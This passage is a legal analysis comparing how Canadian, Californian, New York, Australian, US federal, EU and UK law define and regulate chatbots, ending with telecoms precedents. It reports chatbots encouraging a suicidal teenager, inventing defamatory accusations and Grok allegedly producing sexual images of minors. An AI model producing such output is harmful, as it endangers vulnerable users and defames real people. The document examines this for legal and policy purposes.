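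Naming chatbots also let the drafters avoid a conflict over privacy. In March, when politicians wanted to add chatbots to the old Online Harms Act proposal, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the proposal protected private messages and that a conversation with a chatbot is much closer to private messaging than to publishing. C-34 still excludes private messaging features, but the exclusion applies only to social media and other online services, not to chatbots. Under the bill, operators also need not proactively search for harmful content. The duty to interrupt, however, depends on software automatically examining private conversations, because a chatbot cannot otherwise react to a suicidal message. The two rules are probably compatible, since a suicidal message is not itself "harmful content".

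### "Capable of being used"

In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) mainly criticizes the chatbot provisions for their condition about relationships, calling it "a capability test, not a purpose test". The condition would cover any general-purpose assistant with memory across sessions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though their makers sell them mainly for work and information. It may be broader still, because it refers to "multiple interactions or sessions", so one long conversation could be enough even without memory between sessions.

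A broad definition makes sense because children confide in whatever chatbot they have, regardless of what its maker intended, and a test based on purpose would let a company escape the law by rewriting its advertising. Geist accepted that the duties were reasonable but objected to the uncertainty about who would have them. The bill excludes an AI system that "exclusively serves a purpose specified in the regulations", and no such regulations exist yet. The duties also apply only to chatbots with a significant number of users, which cabinet will define later, or to smaller ones that cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk of harm. Until ministers write those rules, nobody can say how widely the duties will apply.

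Ministers defended this approach in the Commons in October. One Liberal MP claimed that settling every issue in the bill would have made it 1,500 pages long, which Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, thought implausible. A Conservative MP cited the government's estimate that the new Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint its members and make rules. Canada has therefore avoided Britain's difficulty with statutory wording but faces a similar wait for regulations.

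The more specific conditions create their own gaps. The pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed called the definition "too brittle" in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* and warned that it may miss AI toys and learning robots. A talking bear that connects to a model over the internet communicates in the required way, but a child reaches the model through the bear, not through a public website or application. The same is true of a companion that people ring on an ordinary telephone. A school's chatbot that is open only to its pupils is not publicly accessible. An image generator that produces pictures from short descriptions does not converse, so the chatbot duties would not cover a tool for making sexual deepfakes unless its owner had built it into a conversational product.

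The bill could still cover some of these through "online services", a residual category like Australia's. It includes any website or application with which users can interact, except social media services, chatbot services, and sites that mainly sell things or provide search results. Unlike Australia's category, it imposes no duties until cabinet acts. Cabinet can regulate a type of online service only after the Commission has studied it and found a significant risk of harm to children. A holiday blog is therefore unlikely to be regulated. An image generator could be, but its operator would have only the duties to protect children and be transparent, not the longer list for chatbots.

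### California's companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, has a definition that shares much of its vocabulary with Canada's, but a longer list of exclusions. As signed, the law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. California's definition does not mention the internet or a public website, so it covers the talking bear more easily than Canada's does.

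The legislature excluded three groups of products. The first is bots used only for customer service, a company's own operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The second is video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is stand-alone voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions.

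The exclusion for games is the most carefully drawn, because it depends on what the character is unable to talk about. A blacksmith in a fantasy game who can discuss only swords is outside the law. If the studio connects him to a general language model and a player can tell him about her divorce, the exclusion no longer applies. The exclusion for speakers may not last as well. It suits a device that sets timers and plays music, but manufacturers are replacing that software with language models that hold conversations and remember the household. A speaker could therefore lose the exclusion through an update. The exclusion never covered the same assistant on a telephone, which is not a stand-alone speaker.

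SB 243 requires less of companies than the Canadian bill would. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. The protocol covers the message to the fifteen-year-old, but less clearly covers the one encouraging a fourteen-year-old to stop eating. The extra protections do not help a child whose age the company doesn't know. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so families can act without waiting for a regulator, which Kidron thought British families could not do.

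New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines them by their design rather than their capability. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past sessions to personalise the conversation, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. The law excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or greater efficiency. Replika easily fits the definition, but a general assistant that only responds to subjects its user raises may not, even if many people confide in it.

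### A homework helper that becomes a confidant

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps pupils with algebra and essays. A thirteen-year-old uses it every evening, starts telling it about trouble at home and comes to treat it as a friend. The company never intended this, but the underlying model can talk about anything.

New York's law probably does not apply, because the company designed and marketed the product for study and the law does not address what a product later becomes.

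Under SB 243, the answer depends on the words "used only". If the helper answers the child sympathetically each evening, it can meet a social need, and it is then no longer used only for a productive purpose. One child's habits could therefore bring the company under the law without its knowledge. A court might prefer to look at how the company offers the product, but neither the definition nor the exclusion refers to design. The company would be safest making the chatbot decline personal conversation and suggest talking to an adult. That would take the product out of scope but might leave the child with nobody to confide in.

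In Canada, the answer depends on regulations. Ministers could specify education as an exempt purpose, but the helper would be exempt only if it "exclusively serves" that purpose. If those words refer to the company's aims, every homework app would be exempt, including one that a child has come to rely on for comfort. If they refer to what the chatbot will do, only an app that refuses to discuss anything except schoolwork would be exempt. The second reading fits the definition better, because the rest of the definition depends on what a chatbot can do.

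In Australia the helper is a designated internet service whatever the child does with it. If it has weak safeguards and can generate extreme material, it belongs in the strict group for generative AI. Otherwise it may look like an education site, which counts as low risk if any help chat is limited to a business, informational, government service or support purpose. A chat that will discuss a child's family at length is hard to fit within those purposes. If it falls outside them, the company would have to assess the risk properly, taking account of its users' ages.

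The table sets out how the three main laws would treat each kind of chatbot. California's column describes SB 243 as signed in 2025.

| Kind of chatbot | Australia: standard and codes | Canada: Bill C-34 | California: SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | In scope | In scope if it can simulate a relationship and has enough users, or if cabinet designates it | In scope if it can meet social needs |
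| Search-enabled | In scope, possibly under the search engine code | Same test; searching makes no difference | Same test; searching makes no difference |
| Built-in | In scope under the social media codes | Same test, in addition to the platform's own duties | Same test |
| Character service | In scope, most likely as a designated internet service | Same test, whoever wrote the character | Same test |
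| Homework helper used as a confidant | In scope; duties depend on safeguards and the limits of the chat | Depends on regulations not yet written | Probably in scope once it is not "used only" for work |

Under Australia's broad approach, a mistake about scope usually means some unnecessary paperwork for a harmless website. When a law names chatbots, a mistake in the definition can leave a child's toy or a telephone companion with no duties until the legislature notices, although Canada's dormant category of online services may shorten the wait. Australia could use such a broad category because eSafety can write exemptions and new groups in a standard. If every duty had been in the Act, Parliament would have had to distinguish hospitals from chatbots in 2021, before most members knew what chatbots would become.

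## Does the US immunity for online services extend to chatbot output?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from lawsuits over what other people say on them. Congress wrote the protection in general terms, which judges have since applied to search engines, social networks and dating apps. Unlike online safety laws, which impose duties on companies, Section 230 would benefit a chatbot company if its terms are broad enough to include the company's product.

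If Section 230 protects the company whose chatbot encouraged the fifteen-year-old to hurt herself, a judge will usually dismiss her parents' claim before anyone examines how the company trained or tested the chatbot. If it doesn't, the parents still have to prove their case under ordinary law. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could block parts of California's law on companion chatbots. Since *Loper Bright*, no federal agency can settle whether the immunity covers chatbot output by announcing its own reading of the statute.

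### "Another information content provider"

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. An earlier court had ruled that CompuServe, which did not moderate, was not liable. Companies that moderated therefore faced more legal risk than those that did not, and Congress wanted to remove that penalty.

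Section 230(c)(1) forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that an information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore be immune for some content on its site but not the rest.

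The word "another" in the US immunity provision sets much the same condition as "another user" in the UK's Online Safety Act. That condition excludes standalone chatbots from a set of duties in Britain and may exclude them from immunity in the United States.

Read literally, the words "in part" would remove immunity from almost every website, since sites format and arrange what their users write. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed this problem in *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide who saw which listings. Two fair housing groups sued for discrimination.

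The court held that a site helps to develop content, and so loses its immunity, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers and filtering by them. It kept its immunity for an open box marked "Additional Comments", where users wrote what they liked. The judges gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. The site keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling, but not if it deletes "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork", because it has then created the libel itself.

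Roommates.com lost the immunity but still won the case, because the same court ruled in 2012 that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

### An answer that quotes, summarises or invents

Suppose a patient falsely writes on a local forum that a dentist smelled of whisky during an operation. Someone then asks a search-enabled chatbot whether the dentist is any good, and the dentist sues over the answer.

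If the chatbot quotes the post accurately and names the forum, the company has a good claim to immunity, because the patient supplied everything that makes the answer defamatory. In *O'Kroley v Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court protected Google when an automatic search extract placed a man's name beside a description of somebody else's child abuse case. The court thought that shortening and laying out other people's text did not make Google its author. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot may misquote the post, because the model composes quotations word by word, like the rest of its answer, unless its software copies the passage directly.

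A summary is a harder case. Suppose the chatbot answers that one patient has accused the dentist of working drunk. The company's model wrote that sentence, so the company is responsible for it at least "in part". Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide to the cases, warned that even a platform's summary of its users' reviews may count as new content. But the statute's definitions favour the company. An interactive computer service includes a provider of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and summarizing content is a way of digesting it. A faithful summary also adds nothing defamatory to what the post said, so it should keep its protection under the *Roommates.com* test.

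But summaries are often unfaithful. A chatbot that turns one complaint into "patients report that he often works drunk" comes close to deleting the word "not". In *Henderson v The Source for Public Data* (2022), another appeals court refused immunity to a company that sold background reports, because the plaintiffs alleged that the company's own processing of public records had made the reports inaccurate. As Villanueva noted, that court insisted on applying the section separately to each claim and each piece of information. One chatbot reply can contain a quotation, a fair summary and a distortion, so the company might have immunity for only some of the sentences in it.

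In the third version of the answer, the chatbot reports that the state dental board suspended the dentist in 2021, though no source has ever said so. Most lawyers who have written about the question think Section 230 gives no protection here. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the section, takes this view, according to the magazine Reason. So do law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, who discussed the subject in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

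One possible reply from companies is that a chatbot only remixes its training data, so other people supplied the information. Counsel for Robby Starbuck, an activist suing Google over its chatbot's statements, argued in Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* that this reply should fail if the falsehood existed nowhere before the chatbot published it. Their argument is good, though it serves their client. The High Court's finding in *Getty* about what a model's weights store also supports it.

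The other reply is that the user and the model create the output together, a point Reason reported from the law professor Eric Goldman. This argument helps the company most when the user supplied the falsehood, for example by asking for a news story about the dentist's invented conviction. It helps much less when the user asked an innocent question, because a company that is responsible "in part" is still a content provider. The fifteen-year-old supplied a confession, but the harmful words of encouragement came only from the company's software.

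### What judges have decided so far

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in February 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recalled. He was speaking during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of ISIS videos. He thought software that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, which are the activities listed in the definition. He was assuming this to test an argument about recommendations, and the remark is not binding. The court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

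The closest rulings concern advertisements. In *Bouck v Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, victims of a share fraud sued over scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, including one in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to recommend a stock tips group. They alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped make the adverts. The federal judge in California accepted the allegations as true for the time being and held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its tools "literally" generated the images and text, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). A legal blog post, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), said the court reached this answer "relatively easily".

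If a company can lose immunity for an advert that a fraudster ordered, it is hard to see how it could keep immunity for a message nobody asked for. But *Bouck* is an early ruling by a trial court. Crowell & Moring pointed out that neither it nor a similar 2024 decision, *Forrest v Meta*, laid down a fixed rule, because both left the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact. The same court held in *Ryan v X Corp* (2024) that a platform kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. So far, judges have looked at what the AI did, and removing a user's post is an ordinary publisher's decision about somebody else's words.

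Appeal courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers the use of software to select content that others wrote. *Anderson v TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not apply to it. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasted this with *Patterson v Meta* (2025), in which a New York appeal court treated recommendation as a protected editorial function.

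Neither side's reasoning helps a chatbot company much. If choosing a video counts as the platform's own speech, writing a message must count too. The judges in *Patterson* protected the feed because other people had made its content.

A lawsuit over Grok may test how these arguments apply to pictures. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reported that three teenagers from Tennessee are suing xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. xAI could argue that whoever uploaded the photograph and typed the request was the content provider, and that Grok was a neutral tool like the comments box on Roommates.com. The weakness in that argument is that the original photographs were lawful, and everything that made the pictures illegal came from the model, even if a person asked for it.

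### Suing over the design instead

Plaintiffs can try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company built its product. *Lemmon v Snap* (2021) arose from a car crash that killed three young men. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the car had gone faster than 100 miles an hour. Their parents argued that Snap knew young drivers used the filter to record themselves speeding. The Ninth Circuit let the claim go ahead because it treated Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have met that duty without editing or removing anything a user had posted.

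Judges have since allowed similar claims against social networks. In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court rejected Meta's immunity argument in a case about Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

The argument applies less clearly to chatbots than to a speed filter, because a chatbot's main function is to produce words and the harm usually comes from those words. A company can say that a complaint about the "design" of a self-harm message is a complaint about its content. Some features are easier to separate from content, such as the lack of an age check, a character that insists it is a real person, or a failure to interrupt a user who mentions suicide.

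Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, made this kind of claim in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Her son died in February 2024, aged fourteen, after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his death prompted Ofcom's letter later that year. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the chatbot was a defective product. The company answered that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the app was not a product.

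Press accounts differ on whether the company in *Garcia* also relied on Section 230. Semafor reported that the company's lawyers sought dismissal on First Amendment and Section 230 grounds. But a lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025) said the company had not claimed the immunity, and took this as a sign that it probably wasn't a valid defence for chatbots. Quinn Emanuel counted *Garcia* among the cases that courts have handled without relying on Section 230, which fits the second account better.

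In May 2025 the federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that Character.AI could be a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned ideas expressed in conversation. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* overstates this as a complete rejection of the free speech defence, since she left the company free to raise it again later. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

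### Why companies seldom press the defence

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework" (Semafor). AI companies also have tactical reasons to be cautious about invoking it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggested that a defendant who can win on ordinary grounds has little reason to risk a ruling that could take away both its Section 230 and First Amendment defenses.

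The two defences are in tension. Under Section 230, a company argues that the words belong to somebody else. Under the First Amendment, it argues that they are its own expression, or that its users have a right to receive them. A follow-up alert from Crowell & Moring warned that a company could end up with neither defence. In August 2026, in *Meta v Bonta*, a federal judge held that personalised social media feeds were not the platforms' own expression, because they reflected users' interests back at them. The platforms have appealed. A feature that generates something new from users' material might lose Section 230 protection because it creates content, and First Amendment protection because the process is too mechanical.

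OpenAI won *Walters v OpenAI* in 2025 without relying on the immunity. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The Georgia court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, no reasonable person in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. It also found no negligence, because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such mistakes (Quinn Emanuel).

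Google has had less success against Starbuck, who alleges that its chatbots falsely accused him of rape, stalking and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, damages or "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Google did not rely on Section 230 at this stage, and it assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

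The ruling is a weak guide to how such cases will end, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether success is possible. The judge therefore had to accept Starbuck's allegations that the chatbot had admitted sending falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 people and having a bias engineered into it. A chatbot that invents criminal records may well have invented those admissions too. A stronger fact for Starbuck is that he had written to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. A later court may therefore have to decide what a company must do once someone tells it that its model is producing falsehoods about them.

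In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Appeal courts could be slow to decide whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Silicon Valley, held that a company denied the immunity cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticised the ruling because small services will have to pay for long lawsuits before they can secure their protection. The ruling also gives chatbot companies another reason to settle. A German court has already held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, although Google is challenging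 the decision (MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026)).

### Bills that would exclude AI

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the immunity for claims where the underlying conduct involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. The bill did not become law.

The wording would have covered more than chatbots that invent facts. A forum that used a language model to find and delete abusive posts would also be "using" generative AI, so it could have lost its protection against a lawsuit over a post the model missed. *Ryan v X Corp* would also have come out differently. The bill would have treated a faithful summary the same as a fabrication. The present test has the advantage of separating the two, but companies and victims have to find out in court which one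 they are dealing with.

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin took a different approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. The bill would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones, so a lawsuit would start from whether the system was safe.

### The Take It Down Act

In the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, the same type of condition works against the public. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries". That term covers pictures made with software, machine learning, AI or any other technological means, so it should include those made with whatever tools replace today's image generators.

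The Act also requires a "covered platform" to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. A covered platform is mainly one that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content".

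X is clearly such a forum, so it must take down a sexual deepfake posted there. A separate app that makes the same picture for one person is not a forum. The definition also includes services that publish or make available non-consensual intimate pictures in the regular course of business. That might cover a nudification site, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant would have a strong argument that this is not its business. The duty would do little anyway if the picture existed only in one user's account, because the victim would not know to report it. The Act also does not cover text, so it does not apply to the message to the fifteen-year-old.

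A standalone chatbot therefore probably falls outside both laws, because it has no other users whose content could give the company immunity or a duty to remove it.

### Product and consumer law

General consumer law has no such condition. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Villanueva argued that this is a better fit than a statute about other people's posts for a chatbot that invites users to trust it. The FTC has said that there is no AI exemption from consumer law. How much this achieves depends on who runs the agency, which has since set aside a 2024 order against an AI company on the ground that the order burdened AI innovation.

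Product liability law would give families a claim of their own, but it developed for physical goods, and judges have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although it suggested that software which fails to work as designed might be. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, injuring a reader who did so. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

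The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals add that this applies to AI systems and to software used over the internet, so a standalone chatbot qualifies. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

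The recitals also preserve the old distinction between products and information as such. A chatbot company could cite *Krone* and argue that a harmful message is only bad advice. The girl's parents would answer that their complaint is about software that kept encouraging a suicidal child when it could have stopped. The judge in *Garcia* distinguished a chatbot's design from the ideas in its conversation in the same way, and European courts will now have to decide where the boundary lies.

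Britain has not followed the directive. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, but defines a product as a "tangible" item. For now, ministers could use it to set safety rules for a talking bear that runs on a language model, but not for the same model in an app on a child's phone. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim compensation for defective products, but it covers "goods" and electricity, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot on a website counts as either. The Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act.

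## How did telephone and telecoms law take in new services?

Telecoms statutes, like online safety laws, tend to define services by what they do, and companies have disputed those definitions since 1880. A telecoms service may need a licence or have to serve every customer on equal terms, so companies usually argue that their new services fall outside the definition. Judges accepted that argument for Gmail and American broadband, but rejected it for the telephone and paid internet calls.

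### The telephone becomes a telegraph

The Telegraph Act 1869 gave the Postmaster General, who ran the Post Office, a monopoly over sending telegrams in the United Kingdom. A telegram was a message sent by telegraph. The Telegraph Act 1863 had defined a telegraph as "a Wire or Wires used for the Purpose of Telegraphic Communication", together with casing and connected apparatus. The 1869 Act added "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals" to that definition.

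In 1869 every telegraph worked by interrupting an electric current to make clicks, which an operator decoded. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone seven years later. When the Edison company began selling telephone service in London, the Attorney General sued to protect the Post Office's telegraph monopoly.

The company argued that an Act could not cover a process nobody knew about when Parliament passed it, and leading physicists supported it. In *Legal Testimony*, of January 1880, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, swore that he had not contemplated including an instrument like the telephone even when he wrote an "exceedingly general" definition of the telegraph for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought it inconceivable that the monopoly extended to the telephone.

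In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880), the judges rejected the company's argument that telephones fell outside the telegraph legislation. Mr Justice Stephen accepted that nobody in Parliament had been thinking of telephones, but he held that Parliament had used language "embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity" for sending information. He relied on the purpose of the 1863 Act, which let telegraph companies open streets, hang wires over highways and put posts on roofs. Telephone companies had to do the same, and he thought it absurd for the powers and duties to depend on how the wires carried information. The physicists' evidence didn't help the company because the Act's definition of a telegraph did not specify how a signal had to carry its meaning.

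Parliament did not need to amend the Telegraph Acts of 1863 and 1869 to cover telephones. The Post Office licensed telephone companies, and inventors of later devices had to ask for licences too. In 1888 an MP asked why the owners of a "Writing Telegraph" could not have one (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). In 1898 another MP asked whether any court had treated a telephone as a telegraph except for the purposes of the monopoly. The minister read out the court's conclusion that "the telephone is a telegraph" under both Acts, and called its words "very wide" (Hansard). The House of Lords was still applying the 1869 Act to private telephone lines in 1909, when it held in *Postmaster General v National Telephone Co Ltd* that the monopoly covered lines between premises with different owners but not lines between premises with the same owner. Most of the 1863 Act survived until the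 *Telecommunications Act 1984* repealed it.

The definition lasted well, but it was so broad that a monopoly Parliament had created for telegrams also gave the Post Office control over who could run a telephone exchange. Parliament had never debated whether that was a good idea.

The Court of Appeal applied *Edison* when it decided *Quintavalle*, the embryo case, in January 2002, a year before the House of Lords decided the case. *Edison* would give a regulator little help where a law requires another user, because the telephone changed how messages travelled but still connected two people, whereas a standalone chatbot replaces one of them.

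### SkypeOut and Gmail

An EU directive of 2002 defined an "electronic communications service" as a service normally provided for payment that consists "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic communications networks. The definition applied whether the network used copper, fibre or radio. Regulators could require such services to register and to meet consumer protection and security duties.

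SkypeOut was a paid feature that let people call landlines and mobile phones from a computer. Skype argued that it only supplied software, because internet providers and telephone companies carried the signals. The Belgian regulator insisted that Skype was a telecoms provider, and the Brussels Court of Appeal referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). On 5 June 2019, the CJEU ruled against Skype in *Skype v IBPT*. It reasoned that Skype was responsible to users for carrying the calls because it charged them and had contracts with telephone companies to deliver the calls, even though Skype's terms denied that responsibility. Skype then also registered SkypeOut in the Netherlands, according to the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets' *SkypeOut registered as public electronic communication service*.

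Eight days later the same court ruled on Gmail. Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *Developments of the CJEU on the concept of “electronic communications service”* recounts that the German regulator had ordered Google to register, and that Google replied that Gmail did not emit signals and nobody paid for it. The judges accepted that Google took part in conveying signals, since its servers send emails out over the internet. But according to Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice*, the decisive question was whether the service consisted wholly or mainly in conveying signals, and the judges held that it did not. Google also ran its own networks, which Wiggin noted might oblige it to register those activities but did not turn all its web-based services into telecoms services. A German appeal court applied the ruling on 5 February 2020, according to Clifford Chance's *Google's Gmail does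 not constitute an "electronic communications service"* (2020).

The court's reading of the text was reasonable, but the results make little sense to a user. Calling a friend through SkypeOut and emailing the friend both mean communicating through an internet company. The law treated them differently because of Skype's contracts with telephone companies, which users never see. The definition named no technology, but it described the main job of an old telephone company, which was carrying signals. Once the internet separated that job from the service people used, the definition applied to the company carrying the signals and could miss the one providing the service.

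In December 2018, six months before the two rulings, the EU adopted the European Electronic Communications Code, which changed the test and replaced the old directive from 21 December 2020. The Code covers internet access and a new category of "interpersonal communications services", which includes email, internet calls and messaging. It also keeps the old test about conveying signals as a catch-all, so Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Web-Based Email Is Not a Telecom Service* (2019) that the status of some other services would remain unclear. Kate McKenna and a colleague at the Irish law firm Matheson expected both Gmail and Skype to fall within the new category.

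The Code also greatly weakens Google's argument about payment, because an explanatory recital treats personal data and exposure to advertising as possible forms of remuneration. Although the Code adopted the definition the German regulator wanted, Google still does not have to register Gmail as a telecoms service, as the regulator had sought, because the Code exempts communications services that don't use telephone numbers from the general registration system.

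The word "interpersonal" in the new definition matters most for chatbots. The service must enable a direct, interactive exchange of information between a finite number of persons, and those who start or take part in the communication must decide who receives it. A conversation with a standalone chatbot is interactive, but only one person takes part. A recital extends the category to communications that involve a company if there is a human on at least one side. A regulator could try to use this against a chatbot provider, but the recital more naturally describes a customer exchanging emails with a bank. To fix a definition that depended on signals, the EU adopted one that depends on the people communicating, much like the UK Act's requirement for another user.

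### American broadband changes category

In the United States, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service carries information the user chooses between points the user specifies, without changing the information's form or content. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, can require such a service to treat all customers fairly, as telephone companies must. An information service offers the ability to generate, store, transform or retrieve information, among other things, via telecommunications. The FCC has far less power over information services.

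Broadband has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service, because an internet provider moves data and also does things like look up website addresses. In 2002 the FCC classified broadband over cable television lines as an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider, wanted the cable companies treated as telecommunications carriers, which would have forced them to let rivals use their lines.

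In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld, by six to three, the FCC's view that a cable company might offer internet access without offering the transmission inside it. The judges disagreed about the word "offer". The majority reasoned that a car dealer can be said to offer cars without also offering engines. Justice Scalia replied that customers of a pizzeria that delivers would be puzzled to hear that it does not offer delivery. The majority found the statute ambiguous and accepted the FCC's reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, even though an appeal court had previously read the statute the other way.

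The FCC could therefore change its position, and it did so repeatedly, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* describes. The agency classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 so that it could impose net neutrality, the rule that providers must not block or slow lawful websites. It dropped the policy in 2018 and restored it in April 2024. Courts had upheld its earlier changes by deferring to the agency, and the statute's wording stayed the same throughout.

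Courts stopped deferring to the FCC's reading of the statute after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. On 2 January 2025, in *In re: MCP No. 185*, the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's 2024 order, concluding that under the best reading of the statute broadband providers offer only an information service. The FCC had argued that providers merely carry data and that websites supply the information. The court replied that internet access meets the definition of an information service because it gives customers the capability to retrieve information.

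Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explained that the FCC would generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acted. State net neutrality laws stayed in force. In *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*, Public Knowledge, which had supported the FCC, called the decision a major setback for consumers. One advantage of the decision is that broadband no longer changes category whenever a new president appoints new commissioners. Its classification now depends much more on a text from 1996, when most people who went online used a telephone line, and Congress left that text unchanged throughout the dispute. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* predicted that appeal courts would now disagree with one another more often,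 since none of them can settle a question by accepting the agency's answer.

A chatbot fits well within the definition of an information service in the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, because it offers a capability for generating information over the internet. That does little to protect a fifteen-year-old user, since information services have few duties under the Act. A definition can cover a new technology and still leave it almost unregulated if it puts the technology in a lightly regulated category.

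### Autodialers and artificial voices

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated calls, including those made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The Act defines this as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers to call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial them. Telemarketers at the time used machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence, and these could reach emergency lines or tie up a whole block of a company's numbers.

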